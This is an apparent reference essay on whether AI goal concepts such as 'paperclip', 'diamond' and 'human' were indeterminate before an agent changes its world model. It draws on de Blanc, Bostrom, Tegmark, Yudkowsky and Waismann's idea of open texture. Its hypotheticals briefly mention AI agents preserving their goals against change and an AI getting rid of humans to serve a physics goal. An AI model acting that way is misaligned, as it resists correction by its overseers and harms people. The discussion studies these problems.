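# Were goal concepts already indeterminate before the agent's world model changed?

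## Why would a new picture of the world threaten an old goal?

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts to bring about a goal. A goal is always about something, such as paperclips, the temperature of a room, or the welfare of people, and the agent needs a way to represent it. An agent that learns will sometimes find that its representation was wrong in more than the details. The world may not contain the kinds of things the goal is about, or may contain them only in a loose sense. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what happens to the goal then. Some think a competent agent carries it over into the new picture, much as people went on caring about warmth after physicists worked out what heat is. Others think the goal loses its content, and that this counts against a widely held view of how intelligence and goals relate.

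### Goals and the terms that state them

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. If an AI makes paperclips to earn money, paperclips are only a subgoal. If it makes them for no further purpose, they are its final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns, but has a reason to protect its final goals. If an agent stopped wanting paperclips, it would make fewer of them, which is a loss by the standard of the goal it has now. So learning about the world is supposed to change how an agent pursues its final goals, but not the goals themselves.

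Economists and AI researchers often write a final goal down as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number saying how far it satisfies the goal. For a paperclip maximiser, the stock example in this literature, the number is the count of paperclips, and the agent picks whichever action has the highest expected count. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) contains the usual assumption that such a function "fully specifies the agent's concerns". (An AGI is an artificial general intelligence, one that can handle more or less any task.)

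But "each possible state of the world" can only mean each state that the agent can represent, which depends on its ontology, the stock of objects, properties and states it uses to model the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) derives the problem from this dependence. Let O₀ be the agent's original ontology and U: O₀ → ℝ its utility function, which assigns a real number to each state of O₀. In an ontological shift, the agent replaces O₀ with a different ontology, O₁, that it takes to be more accurate. The agent then makes its predictions in terms of O₁, but U assigns no numbers to the states of O₁ because it is defined only on the states of O₀.

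de Blanc's illustration is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the job of holding a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so in effect the utility function depends on the movement of atoms. A quantum ontology has no clear-cut atoms in it and may not mention atoms at all. How warm is the room then? A human physicist would say that it's as warm as it was before. The agent's utility function gives no such answer until somebody adds a rule for translating states of O₁ back into states of O₀. de Blanc proposed one such rule, tried it on a toy agent in a corridor, and called it ad hoc.

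An agent avoids this problem if its utility function depends only on its own sensory inputs, such as a reward signal on a wire. It can change its ontology freely because the inputs stay the same. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, works this way. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory, understandably, since someone who builds a machine to keep a room warm wants a warm room, not a thermometer that reads "warm". The problem affects only goals about the outside world, but those are most of the goals anyone would want to give a machine.

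### The orthogonality thesis

The view under threat is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Intelligence here means only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows that a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns which agents are possible, not which ones are easy to build.

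Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. He finds some support for it in David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. If Hume was right, an agent can't acquire a new ultimate purpose just by learning more facts. But even an agent that learns no moral truths and gains no new motives might find that its new picture of the world no longer includes the thing it wanted.

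In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. According to the weak form, some possible agent makes paperclips for their own sake, since making them is a tractable problem. According to the strong form, such an agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or lacking in self-knowledge, and its only difficulty is working out which actions lead to paperclips. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay humans a fortune for every paperclip. Humans would have no special trouble planning for that, so an agent that wants paperclips should have none either.

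Both forms of the orthogonality thesis require the goal to make sense as a problem. No payment could get anyone to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and Yudkowsky doesn't count this against orthogonality, because the fault lies in the goal. A paperclip maximiser has to be able to ask how many paperclips a plan would produce, and the question has to have an answer. Yudkowsky also grants that it would count against orthogonality if agents had special difficulty continuing to pursue any goal other than benevolence towards all sapient life. An ontological shift might cause either problem.

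### The dissolution thesis

Put as an argument, the worry goes roughly like this:

1. A final goal about the world gets its content from the ontology in terms of which the agent represents it.
2. An agent that grows more intelligent will sooner or later replace its ontology with a different one that it takes to be more accurate.
3. After the replacement, the terms of the old goal no longer determine how good or bad the states are that the agent now believes possible.
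4. Neither the old goal nor the new ontology singles out one correct translation between them.
5. An agent cannot go on pursuing a goal that fails to rank the states it believes possible.

The conclusion is that fixed arbitrary goals such as "make paperclips" do not survive growing intelligence, so it is false that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

We can call this the dissolution thesis, though critics of orthogonality such as Gillis and Taylor put the point in their own ways. Someone can accept much of the argument and still resist the conclusion. De Blanc agrees that goals depend on ontologies and that powerful agents will change their ontologies, but treats the missing translation as something researchers can look for.

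In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2014) starts from two incentives that earlier writers had attributed to almost any capable AI. One is to build a better model of the world, since that helps the AI pursue whatever goals it has, and the other is to keep its present goals. Tegmark suspects that these conflict, because an AI that understands the world better may find that its old goals are "misguided, meaningless or even undefined".

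Suppose that programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of humans and their consciousness, and discovers that souls do not exist. It is now unclear what the AI should do. Tegmark thinks that the same could happen to any goal that people state in today's terms, such as "maximize the meaningfulness of human life".

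Some of Tegmark's supporting evidence is thin. People do change their goals as they grow up and learn things, but they do it for all sorts of reasons, and a child who stops wanting to be a pirate has rarely discovered that "pirate" is undefined. Tegmark also suggests that a machine that understood its own origins might find its goal banal and subvert it, as people use contraceptives to get around the reproductive "goal" of their genes. That would be a case of an agent rejecting a goal that still has its content, which is a different matter. (Yudkowsky's answer was that human brains never represented gene-spreading as a goal in the first place, so people who use contraceptives aren't abandoning anything they once pursued.)

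Tegmark claims much less than the dissolution thesis does. He thinks goals stated in purely physical terms, such as energy, entropy or an arrangement of particles, would stay well-defined however intelligent the agent became. This exemption seems doubtful to me because the agent's goal in de Blanc's example was also a physical quantity, and problems still arose.

The exemption isn't reassuring either. Humans are not the optimal solution to any neat physics problem, so an AI with such a problem as its goal could probably do better by getting rid of them. Tegmark concludes that friendly AI is harder to build than it appears, not that unfriendly AI will stop pursuing its goals.

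### A detector that works and finds nothing

Yudkowsky replied to Tegmark in a September 2014 email, which Tegmark then made public. He imagined an AI whose utility function searches the AI's model of the world for immortal souls, using a perfect soul detector, and values any it finds. In the models that science makes probable, the detector finds no souls because those models contain none. The function is unaltered and still works, so in that sense the goal is stable. What the AI does next depends on details of its design that this description leaves out. Yudkowsky thought one obvious possibility was that the AI would base most of its choices on improbable scenarios in which hidden souls exist after all.

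Let p be the probability the AI assigns to souls existing, and let S(a) be the number of souls that action a would save if they existed. The expected utility of a is then p × S(a) + (1 − p) × 0, which equals p × S(a). If p is one in a million, a plan that would save a thousand souls scores 0.001 and a plan that would save ten scores 0.00001, so the AI still prefers the first. All actions tie only when p is exactly zero. The AI may well behave strangely, since any soul hypothesis that fits all the evidence will be odd, but it still has a goal to pursue.

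*Ontology identification*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar case that doesn't involve theology. An agent that can only conceive of universes made of classical atoms has the goal of making diamond, which it identifies as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When it sees evidence for quantum physics, it ends up serving far-fetched hypotheses in which a giant computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and feeds the agent the results. In effect, it cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon atoms, which don't exist in the real universe. The goal hasn't lost its content. If anything, the agent follows it too literally to be useful to anyone who wanted diamonds.

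So "soul" in Tegmark's story is an empty concept, one that applies to nothing, which is different from a concept whose application is undecided. The logician Gottlob Frege required that, for every object, it be determinate whether the object falls under a proper concept. Puryear's *Frege on Vagueness and Ordinary Language* discusses how a partial definition falls short of this. If "prime" is defined only for the natural numbers, the definition settles that 7 is prime but not whether the moon is. The concept "even prime number greater than two" is empty, but its definition settles, for every number, that the number doesn't fall under it.

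The souls story would contain an undecided case only if the AI had discovered something different, such as a pattern in each brain that outlasts the body indefinitely but has no memories or experiences. The case is undecided if neither the use of the word "soul" nor any other fact settles whether that pattern is a soul.

An empty concept and an undecided case affect the utility function differently. If a concept is empty, every state still has a utility, but the states the AI considers likely all get zero, which may give it little reason to prefer one action to another. If a case is undecided, some state has no utility, and even one missing value can make an expected utility impossible to calculate, because expected utility is a probability-weighted sum over the possible states.

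Other discoveries change our account of a thing without showing that it doesn't exist. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* contrasts heat, which turned out to be disordered kinetic energy, with caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat, which turned out not to exist. Someone who valued warmth can go on valuing it, and the article recommends doing so by default. That recommendation is meant for people whose feelings don't yet follow explicit rules, and it doesn't predict what a machine with a fixed utility function would do. Still, paperclips look much more like heat than like caloric or souls, because physicists won't discover that there are no paperclips. If a new ontology threatens the goal of making them, the more likely problem is that some things in it will be neither clearly paperclips nor clearly not.

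Vulich, also writing about Frege, imagines an island where everyone is either completely bald or covered in hair. The islanders have no trouble saying who is bald. Then a man with thinning hair flies in from the mainland, and they don't know what to call him. An agent's utility function might be like the islanders' concept of baldness. It returned a number for every state in the old ontology, and its designers took it to specify everything the agent cared about. After the shift, it returns no number for some states. The dissolution thesis attributes this to the shift, but that assumes the goal was fully determinate beforehand.

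## What is open texture, and how does it differ from vagueness?

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle who later moved to Oxford, argued in 1945 that hardly any concept we apply to the physical world is fully determinate. Someone can use the word "cat" for a lifetime without hesitating and still have no answer ready for a case that could come up tomorrow. Waismann called this *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts, and his colleague William Kneale supplied the English name "open texture". (The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later borrowed the phrase for rules of law, in a sense that scholars still dispute.)

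### The attack on verification

Waismann's *Verifiability* (1945) attacks a theory of meaning. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) quotes the slogan of Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle: "The meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." On this view, understanding "there is a cat next door" means knowing which observations would establish that it's true. The encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle* credits Waismann with the first explicit formulation of the principle, so in 1945 he was attacking a view he had helped introduce.

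Suppose you go next door to check whether there is a cat there. You see the animal, stroke it and hear it purr. Waismann asks whether you can now be certain that it's a cat, and what you would say if it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. You could call it a cat with extraordinary properties, or you could say that a new species had appeared. Learning the word "cat" gave you no rule for choosing between these descriptions.

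Gold looks like a better-behaved concept, since its spectrum has characteristic lines that seem to define it exactly. But Waismann imagines a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, yet emits a new sort of radiation. He expects the reply that such things don't happen. He agrees that they don't, and thinks it is enough that they might. (Gold is a contested example, because many philosophers think that science, and not past usage, settles where the name of a natural kind applies.)

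Waismann explains open texture by saying that when we introduce a concept, we only "limit it in some directions." We define gold to tell it apart from other metals and from alloys, which is all we need for now. We can always add a rule about radiation, but there will be other directions that nobody has thought about.

Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, explains how open texture is supposed to defeat the verificationist theory of meaning. We can't completely verify a statement because we can't completely define its terms, and we can't completely define them because we can't completely describe real things. A geometer can describe a triangle completely by giving its three sides, but we can always add another detail to the description of a cat, and that detail might make us doubt whether to call it a cat. So no set of observations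 conclusively verifies "there is a cat next door". Since the sentence obviously has a meaning anyway, complete verifiability can't be the test of meaningfulness, as Margalit summarises the argument in *Open Texture* (1979).

Margalit adds that nobody defends complete verificationism any more. What has lasted is the observation about concepts that Waismann used against it.

### Wittgenstein's vanishing chair

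Waismann owed much of this to Ludwig Wittgenstein. From 1928 to 1936 the two were supposed to be writing a book together, at Schlick's suggestion. In section 80 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone says "There is a chair", walks over to fetch it, and sees it disappear. Perhaps the chair was an illusion. But a few moments later it is back and he can touch it, so perhaps the disappearance was the illusion. Then it vanishes again. Wittgenstein asks whether we have "rules ready for such cases" that tell us whether to go on calling the thing a chair.

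In Waismann's paper, a friend across the room vanishes when you go to shake his hand and then reappears. Thornton compares this example to Wittgenstein's chair. In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami also traces a key example of Waismann's to Wittgenstein. Waismann published first, but he had seen drafts of the *Investigations* and had heard Wittgenstein present related ideas.

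The two men drew different lessons. Waismann wants to show that we can't conclusively verify statements about chairs and cats. Wittgenstein asks whether we miss the extra rules when we use the word "chair", and whether the word has no real meaning for us without them. He plainly thinks the answer to both questions is no. A few sections later, he writes that a signpost is in order if it does its job under normal circumstances.

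This is also a reply to Frege's demand for sharp boundaries. A word with a gap in its boundary is usually still useful, since most speakers aren't looking for gaps to exploit. In section 99, Wittgenstein gives the argument for Frege's demand before questioning it. A man isn't locked in a room if one door is left open, so an enclosure with a hole in it seems as good as none. Wittgenstein then asks, "But is that true?"

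### A claim about possible cases

Most of the recent discussion starts from the definition in Shapiro and Roberts's *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019). A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object a such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P applies to a.

The important words in the definition are "there could be". Just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, "cat" can have open texture even if every animal that ever lives is clearly a cat or clearly not one. Waismann can therefore accept that gigantic cats don't exist, and that nobody has ever been stuck over whether to call something a cat. The definition also concerns what speakers have said and done up to now. If they meet the strange animal next year and agree to call it a cat, their agreement will settle the case without showing that it was settled before.

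How much this should worry anyone depends on which possibilities count. A cat that swells to the size of a house may violate the laws of nature, and if so, no one will ever have to classify it. Shapiro and Roberts point out that physicists and chemists care only about worlds with the same fundamental principles as ours, and biologists about a narrower range still. Merely conceivable cases are enough to make Waismann's point about meaning, but for someone who has to act on a concept, the cases that matter are those that could occur, or at least those the person believes could occur.

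Waismann made the claim about most empirical concepts, not all. Shapiro and Roberts find it intuitively correct for artefact words such as "car", "chair", "table" and "house".

### Tall men and surrogate mothers

Waismann kept the word "vague" for terms whose actual use fluctuates, such as "heap" and "pink". Some shades, for example, might or might not be pink. In his view, "gold" needn't be vague in this sense, because its use may be steady. But it may still be unclear whether the word applies in cases that haven't come up.

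He also thought that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate the point about vagueness with "tall". If the borderline cases bother us, we can agree to call a man tall if and only if his height is at least 1.835 metres. This is easy because we know that the doubtful cases all lie along one scale, so we only have to choose a point on it. With open texture, we don't know where the doubt will come from, so we don't know what to make a rule about.

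Even the new rule for "tall" works only if heights behave as they always have. In a later paper Waismann imagines three rods, a, b and c. Every time they are laid side by side, a matches b and b matches c, but a is shorter than c. In a world like that, a man could be as tall as one 1.835-metre rod but shorter than another rod that matched it. We would have removed the vagueness of "tall", but we still couldn't use our rule to decide whether he was tall.

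Shapiro and Roberts take a more everyday example from Simon Blackburn's *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*. The word "mother" is not vague, but technology can allow one woman to produce the ovum, another to carry the foetus and a third to rear the baby. Blackburn thinks it is then fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother. No gradual series leads from clear mothers to clear non-mothers, as one leads from tall men to short ones. We know exactly what each woman did, but we haven't decided which of those things makes someone a mother, because nobody had needed to decide before.

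The formal definition doesn't capture this contrast very well. Use and the facts could also both fail to settle whether a pile of sand is a heap, so "heap" seems to have open texture by the same definition. (Some philosophers would deny this, because they think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover.) Shapiro (2025) concedes the difficulty in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, but answers that cases of open texture typically "come out of the blue", in thought experiments or when people use a familiar word in a new setting, and that the examples are clear enough on their own. This isn't a strict test, but it does mark a difference. Nobody is surprised by a man of 1.83 metres, whereas surrogate pregnancy would have surprised everyone who learned the word "mother" before the twentieth century.

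### Features that always went together

A word can work well for centuries before a case arises where it is unclear whether the word applies. Shapiro and Roberts trace many such cases to a failed presupposition. People use the word on the assumption that certain features occur together, and the assumption is so safe that they never say which feature they are relying on. The assumption fails when something has some of those features but not others.

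Two of the features in Blackburn's example are supplying the egg and carrying the foetus. As long as the same woman always did both, at least four rules fitted every birth equally well: a mother is whoever supplied the egg, whoever carried the foetus, whoever did both, or whoever did either. The rules give different answers when one woman carries a foetus that grew from another woman's egg. By the first rule the mother is the egg donor, and by the second she is the woman who gives birth. By the third the child has no mother, and by the fourth it has two. We can't use the record of past births to choose among these rules, because all four fit it equally well.

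Past explanations of the word might favour one answer. If everybody had always said that a mother is the woman who gives birth, and had meant it as a definition, the case would already be decided. Someone who claims that a word has open texture has to show that nothing of this kind decides the case, which is harder than thinking up a strange one.

If n features have always been present or absent together, past use covers only two of their 2ⁿ possible combinations. For ten features, that leaves 1,022 possible gaps out of 1,024 combinations. This count exaggerates the problem, because many of the new combinations would resemble the old cases so closely that nobody would hesitate over how to classify them. In *Vagueness and Family Resemblance*, Ben-Yami (2015) accepts that some decisions about new cases may be natural or even obvious, and gives the example of mathematicians who extended "number"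 to the complex numbers. He maintains that these were still decisions, and that they extended the concept.

Waismann's examples mostly fit the pattern. We assume that an animal that looks and purrs like a cat will stay roughly cat-sized and won't come back to life after it dies. We assume that whatever passes the chemical tests for gold will also emit the same radiation as gold. But Shapiro and Roberts don't claim that all open texture arises in this way, and one of Wittgenstein's examples probably doesn't. The rules of tennis set no limit on how high a player may throw the ball. There is no such rule because the height of a throw has never mattered, not because features we expected to occur together turned up separately.

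### Mending a concept

When an unexpected case does arrive, Shapiro and Roberts think that it is easy to deal with, and they describe three ways to do so:

- **Decide the case.** The speakers of the language could agree, for example, that the woman who gives birth is the mother.
- **Let the word take several senses.** A geneticist could use "mother" for the donor and a midwife for the woman in labour, much as cooks group tomatoes with lettuce while biologists group them with oranges.
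- **Coin new words.** We can speak of a "biological mother" and a "gestational mother" and stop asking which of them is the mother.

Repairing a concept to settle a particular case is consistent with Waismann's view that open texture has no remedy, because he meant that we can't eliminate the possibility of undecided cases. A repair settles the case in hand but not the cases that nobody has imagined, and its new wording can have gaps of its own.

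Mathematicians have had to make such repairs too. Waismann thought that mathematical concepts were closed, but Shapiro disputes this with the history of "polyhedron", which the philosopher Imre Lakatos reconstructed as a classroom dialogue. By Leonhard Euler's theorem, the numbers of vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a polyhedron satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then somebody proposes a picture frame with mitred corners and a rectangular cross-section, for which the sum is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

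Mathematicians had been proving theorems about polyhedra since antiquity, but according to Shapiro, nothing they had said or done settled whether a picture frame is a polyhedron. Some students in the dialogue dismiss the frame as a "monster" and not a proper polyhedron. Others restrict the theorem to simple, convex polyhedra, or accept the counterexample and look for a more general theorem. Shapiro thinks mathematicians learned a good deal both by tightening the concept and by generalising the theorem. The facts about picture frames didn't force either choice, and mathematicians chose according to what they wanted the concept for.

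There may be no sharp answer to whether "polyhedron" meant the same thing afterwards. Waismann thought that questions of this sort rarely have one, because "has the same meaning" is itself too blurred, and Shapiro agrees with him about the mathematical cases.

### Clear without being precise

Shapiro and Roberts distinguish precision from clarity. A term is precise if it is determinate what it would apply to in any possible situation. It is clear if it is defined well enough for the situations in which people actually use it, and if speaker and hearer both know what they need to know about the context. "Cat" is clear at the vet's even if it is indeterminate whether the word would apply to a cat that rose from the dead. Shapiro and Roberts suspect that precise expressions are very rare, perhaps found only in rigorously defined mathematics. They argue that successful communication requires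 clarity but not precision, since speakers can adapt the language when new situations come up.

This seems right for conversation. Wittgenstein remarks that nobody calls it inexact to give a joiner a table's width less precisely than to the thousandth of an inch. A person who meets an undecided case can also stop and discuss it with others.

A utility function requires more than that. If it counts the things that fall under a concept, the concept has to either apply or fail to apply to everything in every state the agent can represent, including states no one expected. This requirement is much closer to precision than to clarity, and a word's having served people well for centuries shows only that it is clear.

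### What Waismann got wrong

Ben-Yami's 2025 paper criticizes Waismann's version of open texture. It argues, among other things, that Waismann doesn't properly separate semantic points, about what a word applies to, from epistemic points, about what we can know.

The cat passage supports this. Waismann raises two separate problems together when he asks whether you can be certain that there is a cat next door and what you should say if the animal grows gigantic. Suppose that the animal is a very good robot. You might stroke it, hear it purr and still be mistaken, because those checks weren't conclusive. But the concept "cat" is clear enough to settle the case once you open the thing up and find the motors. With the animal that comes back from the dead, you could know every fact about it and still not know what to call it. J. L. Austin, another Oxford philosopher of the period, made the distinction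 more clearly in a passage that Ogleznev quotes. If we have made sure that a bird is a goldfinch and it then explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf, "we don't say we were wrong", Austin writes; "we don't know what to say".

This objection damages Waismann's case against verificationism more than it damages open texture. Some of the uncertainty he describes comes from human fallibility and would remain even if all our concepts were perfectly sharp. Shapiro and Roberts warn against putting too much weight on his talk of verification, and their definition of open texture refers to the facts rather than to anyone's evidence for them.

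Ben-Yami also objects that Waismann seems to think we draw the boundaries of concepts only by defining them. People also draw them in many other ways, such as by pointing at examples, or by gesturing at a patch of ground and saying "Stay roughly here", as in the *Investigations*. This objection also leaves the definition of open texture intact, because that definition refers to established use of every kind. If anything, the objection makes open texture harder to establish, since examples may settle a case that no definition covers.

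The remaining criticism concerns Waismann's description of open texture as "something like possibility of vagueness". Ben-Yami rejects this description, and also thinks it is a mistake to explain vagueness as fluctuating use. Ogleznev defends the description. He reads open texture as a permanent feature of a concept that can keep giving rise to vagueness however often we remedy it. On his reading, a concept that could become vague needn't be vague already, just as someone who could make a mistake needn't have made one.

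That answers the charge that Waismann conflated open texture with vagueness, but not the charge that he misdescribed what happens when an unforeseen case arises. Vulich's islanders do fit his phrase, since their concept of baldness had a possible borderline case that became actual when a newcomer with thinning hair arrived. "Mother" doesn't fit, because the word doesn't acquire a fuzzy boundary between two women when one carries the other's child. Nor would a very high throw in tennis be a borderline case of a legal height. Ben-Yami had already pointed out in 2015 that a gesture and the words "Stay roughly here" mark out a region, though not sharply, whereas the rules of tennis mark out no range of heights. If the authorities ever had to limit the height of a throw, they would therefore be adding a new rule rather than making an existing one more precise.

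So an unforeseen case can leave a concept undecided in two ways. Like the newcomer's hair, it may fall on a part of a scale we already use where we never had to draw a line. Or it may differ from earlier cases in a respect that never affected how we used the word.

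## Do "paperclip", "diamond" and "human" have undecided cases already?

Writers on AI goals often treat the paperclip maximiser's goal as fully specified. They think it only needs to make more paperclips, with no doubt about what counts as success, whereas an AI that has to promote human welfare must first find out what welfare is. If they are right, any doubt that appears after an ontological shift must come from the shift.

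We can test this without new physics by taking some odd objects that we can fully describe in everyday words and asking whether our use of "paperclip" already settles what to call each one.

### Paperclips that can't hold paper

The word "paperclip" clearly applies to plastic paperclips, even though they contain no wire, because shops have long sold them under that name and speakers call them that without hesitation.

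A half-bent wire is harder to classify. The usual paperclip is a steel wire with three bends. If the machine stops partway, the wire may have one bend, two, or two and part of a third, and there is no obvious point at which it becomes a paperclip. This is ordinary vagueness, as with "tall", and a factory that pays by the clip could rule that a wire counts once the third bend passes 170 degrees.

Now suppose that a fault on the production line welds a clip's loops together. The object has the shape and the metal of a paperclip, and somebody made it to hold paper, but it can't hold any. Here we have no scale on which to pick a point. We have just never had to decide whether a paperclip is a thing with a certain shape, a thing that can do a certain job, or a thing that somebody made for that job. This is open texture, as with surrogate mothers. (You could reply that a defective clock is still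 a clock, so a defective paperclip is still a paperclip. That is a sensible way to extend the word, though not obviously one that past use forces on us.)

A clip too small to hold paper combines the two problems. If a paperclip shrinks by degrees, it eventually can't hold even one sheet of office paper, which is about a tenth of a millimetre thick, although it still has the shape of a paperclip.

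The AI's own products may be the strangest undecided case. People have so far made paperclips to hold paper together, but a paperclip maximiser makes them for their own sake.

| Object | Usual shape | Can hold paper | Made to hold paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel clip from a shop | yes | yes | yes |
| Clothes peg | no | yes | no |
| Clip welded shut by a factory fault | yes | no | yes |
| Full-sized clip made by a paperclip maximiser | yes | yes | no |
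| One-millimetre clip made by a paperclip maximiser | yes | no | no |

A clothes peg clearly isn't a paperclip, so being able to hold paper isn't enough. Most people would probably accept the maximiser's full-sized clips, since they would work well in an office. If we accept the welded clip too, we could be following a rule about shape alone, or one that requires the shape plus either the ability to hold paper or the purpose of holding it. The full-sized clip and the welded one count as paperclips under both rules, but the one-millimetre clip counts only under the first. The difference is large, because the steel in one 33-millimetre clip would make nearly 36,000 one-millimetre clips.

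### What counts as diamond

The concept of diamond seems more precise. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, Yudkowsky defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (joined by shared electrons) to four other carbon atoms. He chose the example because the definition seems crisp, which keeps the messier problem of stating human values out of the discussion.

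The definition does decide many cases, though not always as a jeweller would. An atom on the surface of a crystal has fewer than four carbon neighbours, so it doesn't count. In a one-carat stone that hardly matters, since fewer than one atom in a million is on the surface. But the molecule adamantane contains no diamond by this definition, because none of its ten carbon atoms has four carbon neighbours, even though they have the same arrangement as a small piece of diamond.

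Impurities have a similar effect. If a nitrogen atom replaces one carbon atom deep inside the crystal, the count falls by five, because it loses the replaced atom and its four neighbours, which now have only three carbon neighbours each. Natural diamonds often contain nitrogen, and blue ones get their colour from boron, but jewellers call them all diamonds.

If "diamond" means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, then the central atom of every neopentane molecule counts as diamond, even though neopentane is a gas at room temperature.

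The definition gives a number for each of these cases, so none of them is undecided under it. But it isn't a sharpening of the ordinary word "diamond". A sharpening decides all of a concept's undecided cases and leaves its clear cases unchanged, and a gas clearly isn't diamond. An agent given this definition would have a fairly crisp goal, but the goal wouldn't quite be diamond.

Even the definition is vague, because it relies on the word "bonded". Neighbouring atoms in diamond sit about 0.154 nanometres apart. When heat drives an atom off the surface, its bonds weaken gradually as it moves away from its neighbours, so at any moment a few atoms in a hot crystal are partway between bonded and free. A cut-off distance would remove this vagueness, but until somebody chooses one, the count has borderline cases in the same chemistry that the definition comes from. This doesn't damage Yudkowsky's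 argument, since he only needed a goal precise enough to isolate a different problem.

### Ancestors, embryos and ventilators

Anyone who wants a safe AI will probably want its goal to mention humans. "Human" has undecided cases of both kinds.

If you trace your ancestry from mother to mother for about seven million years, you pass through roughly 300,000 generations and arrive at a creature that was also an ancestor of chimpanzees and clearly wasn't human. At no step did a mother give birth to a child of an obviously different kind. So many of the ancestors in between are borderline cases of "human".

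It is less clear whether "human" includes Neanderthals. They made tools, buried some of their dead and had children with our ancestors, and biologists still disagree about whether they were a separate species. We rarely notice that the word is undecided here because every population that might have forced us to decide has died out.

An embryo also develops gradually, so "human being" is vague over some part of pregnancy, at least as many people use the phrase. But some questions about embryos are not matters of degree. For roughly the first two weeks, an embryo can still split into identical twins. If an AI's goal depends on the number of humans, should it count an embryo that will split tomorrow as one or two? Fertility clinics can also keep embryos frozen for decades, so an embryo can be alive without developing.

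Of the three concepts, "human" has the clearest case of open texture, which is brain death. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function all stopped within minutes of one another, so it didn't matter which of them "dead" referred to. Then hospitals got mechanical ventilators, which can keep the heart beating in a body whose brain has permanently stopped working. Many legislatures and courts have decided that such a body is not a living human. The medical facts didn't settle the question, so they had to choose which of the old signs mattered.

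These choices have consequences that the choice about half-bent wires lacks. In Arbital's example, asking whether a chimpanzee is truly a person is mostly asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, and a precise definition of "person" in terms of brain regions would answer that question without any argument for the answer. People on both sides of the dispute over embryos would agree that it is about more than the meaning of a word. Many also think it has a right answer, which makes the embryo a weaker example of an undecided case than the welded paperclip.

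### Readings that part at the extremes

Familiar things can produce undecided cases too. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that a value concept can fail simply because we have too much of something familiar.

People with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, so it's convenient to call them simply "strong". But the person with the strongest arm usually isn't the person with the strongest grip. If one of two very strong people has the stronger arm and the other has the stronger grip, there may be no clear answer to which of them is stronger.

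Alexander thinks happiness works the same way. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. Yet nobody doubts that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. A child learns "happy" from clear cases like these, which don't settle how much life rating, emotion and meaning each count. So two people can learn slightly different concepts and never notice.

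An example with invented numbers shows how. Let s be a country's life satisfaction and e its positive emotion, each out of 10. Suppose that, of Alexander's two learners, Mr. Red has a concept of happiness that amounts to 0.7s + 0.3e and Ms. Green has one that amounts to 0.3s + 0.7e. North Korea, with s = 2 and e = 2, scores 2 for both. Finland, with s = 8 and e = 6, scores 7.4 for Red and 6.6 for Green. Costa Rica, with s = 6 and e = 8, scores 6.6 for Red and 7.4 for Green. Both learners rank North Korea last, but they disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier. Red's score minus Green's is always 0.4(s − e), so their scores differ more as the gap between s and e grows.

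Alexander compares moral theories in the ordinary world to San Francisco Bay Area train lines on the stretch where they share a track. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all say that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. With enough power to rearrange the universe, utilitarians might fill it with rats on heroin, and religious believers might fill it with people singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Each group would find the other's best outcome appalling. This divergence is greater than in the comparison with strength, where even the people with the strongest grips still have fairly strong arms.

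Worse, the disagreement can arise within a single person. Alexander says his own moral sense tells him to follow all the lines at once, which works only while they run together. He adds that this is a problem for people who, like him, think morality depends on our conception of it. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can reply that we should do whatever is actually right.

Everybody in these stories agrees about what the world contains. Red and Green don't differ over any fact about Finland, and the utilitarian and the believer could share the same physics and biology. How far someone can push the world in one direction does change, so a concept like "happiness" can stop ranking outcomes even if the agent's ontology stays the same.

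*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* argues that positive emotion and meaning don't go together even in ordinary lives. It says the most meaningful life is a constant struggle against adversity, so a person has to give up a unit of one to get a unit of the other. This seems exaggerated, because the prisoner in chronic pain may well have little of either. But if it were true, readings of "happiness" would conflict in everyday cases too, and the concept would be less determinate than Alexander thinks.

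### How far people agree about categories

Philosophers' examples might only show what troubles philosophers. Psychologists have asked larger groups.

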